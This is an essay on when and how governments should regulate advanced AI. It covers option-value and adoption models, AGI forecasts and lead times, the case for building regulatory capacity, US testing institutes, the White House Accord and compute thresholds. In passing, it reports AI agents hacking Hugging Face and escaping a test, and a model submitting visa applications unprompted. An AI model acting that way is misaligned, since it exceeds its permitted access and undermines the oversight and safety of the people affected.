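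Robert Pindyck's simplest model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. In it, a government can permanently end emissions at a cost it can never recover. Without uncertainty, it should act once the damage from another unit of pollution reaches the cost of preventing it. Uncertainty about future damage multiplies this threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. If the discount rate is 4% a year and the cost of the damage has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, γ is 2, and the government should wait until the damage is twice as high as it would need to be without uncertainty.

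That doubling comes from the assumption that the government can never reverse the policy. A reporting duty that parliament can repeal next year needs much less evidence to justify it than a treaty that obliges companies to scrap data centres. The best candidates for early action are cheap, reversible rules against permanent harms, because waiting for more evidence could allow damage that no later policy can undo.

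Option value may still matter less than the theory suggests. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions did, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. People disagree about such questions far more for advanced AI than for forests.

### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. The economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

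Two further assumptions drive the model's results. The first is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, since software that writes better also writes better disinformation. The second is that society learns as time passes, whether or not anybody is using the technology, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

A planner who cares about everyone should then let a sector switch when

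this year's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck after a disaster.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman initially set μ at 20%, λ at 5% a year (an average wait of 20 years), and η at one half. Multiplying these gives only a 0.5% chance per year that disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. But in the most dangerous sector, damage is five times output and continues forever, so with the slower of their two growth rates the loss is worth more than 300 years of the sector's initial output. The expected loss per year is therefore more than one and a half years' output, which no gain from switching could match at the start.

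μ falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%.

Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth makes faster adoption worthwhile.

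Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still make money for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could fully correct both problems, but a uniform tax could not change the order. A simpler policy would let low-harm sectors choose when to adopt and make high-harm sectors wait until a set date.

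The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight, though the reasoning about irreversible damage still holds. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year, and under their formula no sector switches for about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster. A clinic whose software already finds more tumours than its doctors do would have reason to start sooner. Their model also breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate of 4%, so it cannot describe the explosive growth that some people expect from advanced AI. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution.

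### The case for learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changed Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about how people learn of harm and got a different answer. He calls their kind of learning "lab learning" because a laboratory could do it before anyone used the product. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice.

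His model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but that there is a 26% chance AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 40 in each period. These numbers are invented and ignore discounting. The average damage per period is 26% of 40, or 10.4, which exceeds the benefit by 0.4. A planner who could never learn anything would therefore not use AI.

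Now suppose that using AI everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that the planner can then withdraw it. The first period still has an expected loss of 0.4. In the second, the planner keeps AI only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 74% of 10, or 7.4. The plan's expected gain is 7 overall, and full adoption would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were below 40%, compared with 25% without learning.

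If nobody can withdraw AI once people use it, full adoption loses 0.8 over the two periods, while using it in half the economy gains 1.35. Half the use gives the planner half the chance of noticing any harm, but also leaves only half the damage if harm appears. If no harm appears, the planner extends AI to the rest of the economy. So a planner who would otherwise have rejected AI should try it on a limited scale, as long as the odds are not much worse than those assumed here. A planner who already expected AI to do more good than harm should become more careful, because full adoption would give up the chance to stop halfway.

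Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about irreversibility but disagrees about where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also suggest studying learning through use in later work, and accept that it could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside the lab, as drugs and building materials mostly do, but badly when the effect depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but later change a whole society's habits. A chatbot might make students lazy in its first year but be a good private tutor for them in its fifth.

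For AI, both are right about different harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and learning this through use would mean waiting for an attack. No laboratory test can show whether ten years of talking to chatbots makes people lonelier, so Gans's advice seems better for harms of this kind, provided that officials measure the effects and can still withdraw the product. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to handle than either, because people would learn about it only through wide use and might by then be unable to reverse it. A limited trial would reveal little, since workers in one region keep their bargaining power as long as the rest of the country needs workers.

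Gans adds that discovering a flaw in the dominant kind of AI is useless if regulators have no alternative to switch to. He therefore wants governments to fund kinds of AI that the market is neglecting.

Neither model covers the development of frontier AI. In both, the danger comes from companies adopting a technology, and a planner can stay safe by not adopting it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in testing, so slower adoption by shops and hospitals would not have prevented the hack. Testing such systems in a laboratory can itself cause the harm that the tests are meant to detect.

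### Which work should come early

A government can also do some of its work now and some later. Toby Ord made this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He began with "nearsightedness", his term for people seeing a distant problem less clearly than a close one. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then find that a different approach mattered more, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more when the threat is near.

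Ord described four kinds of work that should come early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they happen early. Work that attracts more people and money can grow, and Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also consist of steps that people must take in order, as builders must finish the ninth storey before the tenth, though he was least certain about this reason.

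He guessed that specialised research done too soon might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He offered no data for either figure. He also acknowledged that some specialised research must come early to show whether a risk is real.

Ord wrote for people choosing careers and projects, but much of his reasoning applies to governments. Training officials who understand AI is useful however the technology develops, whereas a detailed test for one type of model may be obsolete before it is needed. Governments also have to follow long sequences of steps, since they cannot inspect a laboratory before they have inspectors, or hire inspectors before parliament has created an agency.

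His advice to leave specialised work for later was based on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Among leading researchers, the median date was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. Twelve of those years have passed, and most forecasts have moved earlier, so the same argument now supports much more direct work than it did in 2014.

### An illustrative calculation

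An example with invented numbers shows how acting, waiting and preparing compare. An AI system has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a rule that costs 10 would prevent the loss. Doing nothing would cost 20 on average, so acting now is better than doing nothing.

By waiting, the government would learn whether the danger is real, and in four cases out of five it would avoid paying 10 for the rule. But suppose that half the time it learns too late. If the danger is real, it is then equally likely to lose 100 or pay 10 for the rule. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (50 + 5) = 11, slightly more than the cost of acting now, which is 10.

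If p is the chance of being too late, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (100p + 10(1 − p)), or 2 + 18p. The loss from acting at once is 10, so waiting is better when p is below about 44%.

Now suppose the government spends 1 on preparation, such as drafting the rule and training the people who would enforce it, and this cuts the chance of being too late to 20%. The expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × (20 + 8) = 6.6, which is lower than that of either other plan. Preparation would still have a lower expected cost than acting now as long as it brought the chance of being too late below about 39%.

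This result is easy to overturn. The table keeps the same costs and the same chances of being too late, but changes the danger:

| | Loss of 100, 20% chance | Loss of 100, 40% chance | Loss of 1,000, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait** | 11 | 22 | 101 |
| **Prepare, then decide** | 6.6 | 12.2 | 42.6 |

With a 20% chance of danger, preparing first is better than acting now only while the possible loss is below 185. If the loss could be much larger, a one-in-five chance of being too late is too great a risk, and the government should act at once or find a way to react much faster. The right timing therefore depends heavily on whether the impacts are limited or far-reaching. Preparing and then deciding suits most limited harms, but for an irreversible catastrophe it is enough only if the preparation almost always works.

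The example also overstates the case for early action, because it assumes the government already knows which rule would work. If a rule written today had only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, acting now would cost 10 plus half of the original 20, or 20 in total, which is no better than doing nothing. If it waits, the government may learn how to write the rule as well as whether it needs one.

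### Lead time and the forecasts of 2026

The chance of acting too late depends on lead time, the time between deciding to use a policy instrument and having it work. If an inspectorate takes four years to set up, a government that wants one working by January 2031 has to begin in January 2027.

Lead times can be longer than the time it takes to pass a law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. According to Eguiluz and colleagues, the Act gave member states until August 2026, about five years after the proposal, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision. The 29 European experts whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on how authorities carry them out and enforce them than on their technical details. Governments estimating lead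 times should therefore include the time it takes to start enforcing a law after it passes.

Nobody knows when governments will need rules for much more advanced AI, but forecasts give a rough idea of the odds. Ord collected several in the essay *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median year was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord converted the forecast into American presidential terms, which also shows how often an instrument would come too late:

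| Instrument works by | Lead time if work starts in January 2027 | Chance that such AI comes first, on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2029** | 2 years | 28% |
| **January 2033** | 6 years | 63% |
| **January 2037** | 10 years | 76% |

Ord's own forecast was later and even wider. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the speed of scientific progress. His median was 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away, and he gave about a one in five chance that it would arrive within five years. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said transformative AI was likely a decade away.

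These forecasts can lead well-informed people to different decisions in 2027, even if they agree about the danger and the cost of the rule. Suppose the loss is 100, as in the first case calculated above, and a government would study the danger for two years and then need four more to put its rule into practice. It would finish in January 2033. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance that this would be too late is 63%, above the 44% at which acting now becomes better. If the government prepared during the two years of study and cut the remaining work to two years, it would finish in January 2031. That is around or just after his median date, so the odds of being too late would still be about even, and acting now would still be better. On Ord's forecast, the same preparation would leave about a 20% chance of being too late, so the government should prepare and wait.

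Forecasters probably won't settle the question of when AGI will arrive any time soon. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. Since 2023 Kokotajlo has moved his dates later and the more sceptical Ege Erdil has moved his earlier, but each still gives a very wide range. Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He compares a minister who picks the most comfortable date in the credible range to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

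The dates also refer to AI's capabilities, and a particular harm may come earlier or later. Agents broke out of a test in 2026, years before most of these median dates, while large effects on jobs may come years after the technology that makes them possible. Governments therefore need a separate estimate of when each policy will be needed. A rule on how labs contain the systems they test is already overdue, but governments may have decades to design a new tax system for an economy with little paid work.

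Long projects are still worth starting. Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, and that specialists in AI risk may neglect work that takes years to have an effect.

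A late arrival would also change what the rules have to deal with. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies might lead the industry, China might have overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment might have made voters much keener on regulation. A law that names today's companies or relies on today's chip supply could then fail, even if it had been ready for years. A treaty that took ten years to negotiate would have to survive such changes, and on Kokotajlo's forecast it would have only about a one-in-four chance of being ready in time. That chance may still be a good reason to start negotiating over a danger that no country can manage alone.

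## How can governments prepare before they know which rules are needed?

A government can train inspectors before it knows exactly what they will inspect. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) bases its strategy on this idea, arguing that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now and spend freely on becoming able to regulate it well later. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Charlie Bullock is a research fellow.

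The strategy rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody can say what such AI will be able to do, how it will help or harm people, or which policies would deal with it best. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait for the technology to arrive. Forecasts such as Ord's make the first assumption easy to accept, and the fourth restates the lead-time problem.

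Winter and Bullock's strategy is "radical" because it would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and the arrival of advanced AI puts $100 trillion at stake, roughly a year of world output. If the measure has a 5% chance of working, it breaks even when success is worth $20 billion, only 0.02% of the stakes. For the measure to repay its cost a thousand times over, success would have to be worth $20 trillion, or 20% of the stakes, which is a lot to expect from a reporting rule. The argument also applies equally to every measure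 that might help, so a government can't use it to decide which to pay for first. It still has to decide, because experts and parliamentary time are limited even when there is enough money.

### Three alternatives

Some people would leave AI to the market. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that standards developed through practice are slower and messier than a licensing system but adapt better and are less likely to protect established companies. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people burned dirtier fuels instead. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and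 Winter and Bullock expect AI to matter to armies in a similar way. A government that hasn't prepared would then regulate hastily and badly.

Governments would still need people who understand AI if they used private regulators, because someone has to oversee those regulators. In the proposals by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a government office approves the private regulators and can remove bad ones.

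They argue against the precautionary principle on the grounds that AI might also prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies restricted it. Given the uncertainty on both sides, they prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak evidence about a technology that could end civilisation, because if an earlier one had done so, nobody would be here to observe it.

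In a third approach, anticipatory governance, governments try to predict harms and write the rules in advance. Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at this. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Their own strategy also relies on predictions, but only broad ones, such as that transformative AI may come and will have military uses.

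### Reporting to government

The first proposed capacity is the ability to get information from AI companies. Some laws make companies publish their safety policies, and others make them report confidentially to a government office. Confidential reports can contain more because a company doesn't have to worry about giving trade secrets to its rivals or instructions to criminals.

The United States nearly adopted such a rule. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed that companies building the most advanced systems report their internal safety tests and how they protect their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to basing the rule on the Defense Production Act, which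 gives the president power over industry for national defence. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

In October 2026, the president's new AI task force revived part of the idea when it told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their systems (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A test in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications had prompted the instruction. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

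Incident reports can't fully replace the abandoned rule, because they reach officials only after something has gone wrong and a company has noticed it. With regular reports on safety tests, officials would also learn about a model that was becoming more dangerous but had not yet caused an incident. Without a law, each company also has more freedom to decide what counts as an incident.

### Public testing institutes

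Officials who receive a safety report need to be able to check it. In the United States, that job belongs to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and its website now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

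The American institute has far less money than the British one, although most of the leading AI laboratories are American. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan. By that article's count, the British institute had more than three times the staff and almost six times as much money, which would be just under $90 million. Winter and Bullock say it had ten times as much money, probably because they start from the $10 million figure.

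The testing institutes face limits besides funding. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports of that order. Officials can still use unpublished tests, but outside researchers can't check them for mistakes. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Neither institute can order a company to fix what it finds.

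Many politicians want CAISI to have more money. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the institute in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. FedScoop reported that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Obernolte said the incident showed how urgent CAISI's work was. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, urges Congress to increase CAISI's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. Burns's case suggests that protection matters as much as money, since even a well-funded institute can do little if the White House keeps changing its leaders.

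### Whistleblowers, stolen models and hiring

Employees often learn of a danger before any inspector does. California protects most workers who report that their company has broken a law, but a company can release a very dangerous AI model without breaking one. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal but might have done great harm. California's newer law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks, so it would not cover an engineer who came across one by chance.

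Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill this gap by protecting anyone who tells a suitable agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. American railway workers already have similar protection. Congress had not passed the bill when Winter and Bullock wrote in April. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026, but it generally doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of EU law.

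Security also keeps options open. If a company finds that a new model is dangerous, it can delay the release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government or a criminal group has already stolen the model's weights. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary security standards and make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Defense Department already does with its suppliers. They think companies could learn from the government because it has protected classified information for decades. In April they still considered the existing standards far from comprehensive.

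All of these measures require skilled officials, who can earn many times more at an AI company. Bullock (2026) mentions ten-figure pay offers from Meta, and a single offer of $1 billion would cover CAISI's 2026 appropriation for a hundred years. No government can match that, so the proposals rely on other attractions and on faster hiring. The United States could keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. The EU could resist pressure to divide its posts among nationals of different member states. Britain has made recruiting researchers from the leading laboratories one of AISI's official targets. The House bill, by contrast, would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well.

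### Scientific advice through the United Nations

Most countries have no institute like AISI. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, partly to give them a shared account of the evidence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or organisation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

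The panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year. Its founding resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot recommend a treaty in response. It has no right to test models or see companies' confidential data. It may still help governments agree on the facts before they negotiate, as the international panel on climate change has done. Because models improve every month, a yearly report will often be out of date on them. It is better suited to questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how AI affects jobs in poor countries.

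Stan reported that the task force had commissioned the US president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that he called "morally binding". The companies that signed it promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though later reports name SpaceX in place of xAI.

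It had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

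The accord is a good test of how much capacity governments can build by asking. It produced dates within ten weeks, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. The dates are close enough that the public will soon know whether the companies met them. But Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also arrive a month before the standards they would presumably check.

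Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge both whether a company follows its safety policy and whether the policy is good enough. Under the accord, auditors check companies against internal standards, so a company could pass even if its standards were weak. Most of the new capacity will also belong to the companies. Officials will learn from it only if they receive the auditors' findings, and they will still need experts who can understand them.

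### Would governments use the capacity too soon?

Bullock describes the objection that officials who can test and restrict models may do so too early or for bad reasons. *Radical Optionality* replies that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that reporting duties and expert staff give officials very little power to restrict anything.

Events in June 2026 tested this reply. On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Within weeks the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos out of public access. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it did not want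 this to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a supposedly voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval system.

This supports the objection less than it first appears to, because the framework was not due until 1 August and officials cannot have used it in June. They used export controls, which they already had. Transformer found that CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model days beforehand and that the results seemed to have little influence on the decision. The government thus intervened abruptly despite its weak expertise, which is closer to what Winter and Bullock feared from an unprepared government than to what their critics feared from a prepared one. The framework could still make later interventions easier, because officials who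 see every important model a month early have a regular opportunity to object.

### Who controls the people who prepare?

A flexible system shifts decisions from parliaments to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept that this can weaken democratic control, for instance when an agency skips the usual public consultation to act quickly. They answer that poor preparation is worse for democracy, because a government surprised by transformative AI might put AI development under secret military control.

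Events in the United States since April have strengthened this objection. The White House completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to release it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. Secrecy about the details of a cyberattack test is reasonable, since attackers could learn from them. It is much harder to justify for the rule that determines which companies the framework applies to, because voters can't hold a government to account for a rule they haven't seen.

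The more serious fear is deliberate abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, perhaps including limits on what a model may output. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Like MacAskill's similar proposal, this would do little against leaders who can change the law.

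Their best reply is that some capacities help a government protect its citizens without giving it much more power to threaten them. Whistleblower protection and security against theft are clear examples. Testing before release is a less comfortable one, because it is harmless while the testers only report what they find but gives them power once a company needs their approval. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June that the president can fire the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy and technology companies, at will. If the same applies to a future AI agency, the White House supervision that *Radical Optionality* counts as a safeguard could be how the government abuses its power.

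### Is it too late for preparation alone?

Other critics think governments should already be restricting AI. Miotti is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report on Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for a more moderate step, that Congress should legislate now, because a later president can undo executive measures as easily as the current one made them.

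Winter and Bullock concede that preparation might not be enough, and substantive regulation might be necessary, if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers to the public were appearing. They also advise supporters of stricter rules to back capacity building in the meantime, since a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This advice is reasonable, because any ban would also need inspectors and experts. But politicians with limited time may fund an institute and feel that they have dealt with the problem.

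The larger weakness is that they never say how to tell when preparation should end. OpenAI's agents escaped after their essay came out, and the escape could count as a first sign of serious danger or as a limited accident that the industry can learn from. A strategy of keeping options open needs a rule for when to use them, because without one officials can always decide to wait for slightly better evidence.

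A government can also follow only the part of the advice that costs the treasury nothing, avoiding new rules without paying for experts and tests. Federal politicians in the United States have passed few rules for frontier AI and have given their testing institute about $15 million for the year, far less than the almost unlimited spending that was supposed to make it safe to wait.

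## Can rules be written to change as AI advances?

A trigger is a condition set in advance that brings a rule or commitment into effect. Legislators can write one into law now, even if they don't know when the condition will be met. Some building codes, for example, require sprinklers only above a certain height. An AI law can similarly exempt most models and impose safety duties only once a model, or the company that makes it, exceeds a threshold. But the features of AI that are easy to measure are only loosely connected to danger, and the connection changes every year, so lawmakers also need a way to adjust the threshold.

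### What a threshold can measure

Most AI laws with a threshold base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, when there is no model to test, so it knows early which duties it will have.

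On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is new evidence that compute tracks ability only loosely. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold would probably cover more additional models from Anthropic than from them.

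backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, inspectors who watch only the very largest training runs would miss much of what one leading company does.

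A capability threshold applies when a model can do a particular dangerous thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% succeeded without it and 40% with it (invented figures), the model would have quadrupled their chances. Such a test measures the danger much more directly than compute does, but it is slow, and testers have to repeat it for each new model.

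Tests also become less informative as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a 2020 exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. In June, METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

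Company size is the easiest thing to check because accountants already measure revenue, and a revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups. But a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without having a product. Lawmakers usually combine size with compute for this reason, though the strictest duties then apply only to models that meet both conditions.

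### The $100 million model

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used fixed thresholds. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. At the time, these thresholds seemed likely to cover only the next generation of the largest models.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that rate holds and chip prices stay the same, a model that cost $100 million to train in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, could be matched for $12.5 million two years later and about $1.6 million by September 2028. The bill would have raised its $100 million threshold each year with inflation, while the cost of training a dangerous model was falling.

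It did give a state agency the power to change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the dollar threshold would have stayed fixed in the statute, and a model had to exceed both to be covered. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A model trained with half as many would cost about $70 million. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to include that model, the law would not have covered it because its training cost was below the dollar threshold.

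Supporters of the bill could answer that they wanted to regulate whoever was spending the most, and leading developers' budgets have grown. A cost threshold suits that purpose better than it suits catching every model above a fixed level of danger. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. New York's legislators also first passed the RAISE Act with a $100 million test, but the governor's amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue.

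### Who may move the line?

A legislature can let a regulator update a threshold set in law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on, for instance, its abilities or its number of business users. A company with a model above the threshold can try to show that the model isn't dangerous. The threshold therefore determines whether the Commission or the company has to make its case first, so a badly chosen one does less harm.

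California kept more control with its legislature. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, but only legislators can change them. This is slower, and it gives lobbyists another chance to stop an update. It also means officials can't extend the law to new companies on their own. California's procedure would have been burdensome for US export officials, who had to revise their definition of a fast computer six times within a decade.

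A law can require regular reviews of its own rules. The AI Act requires a yearly check of its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and a full review by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is a long time in AI, and a review produces only a report. Its main value is to prompt the legislature to discuss changes without waiting for a scandal. International agreements can go further. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, lets its members tighten existing limits without a new treaty.

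An expiry date goes further than a review because the rule ends unless lawmakers renew it. Ojanen and colleagues list such "sunset clauses" among the experimental methods that can help a law keep up with technology. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons", passed in 1994, lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. Expiry dates suit powers that a government might abuse, such as emergency control over data centres, because ministers must justify those powers again to keep them. They are much less suited to protections against irreversible harm, because a company that wanted to get rid of a safety test would only need to delay the vote on renewing it.

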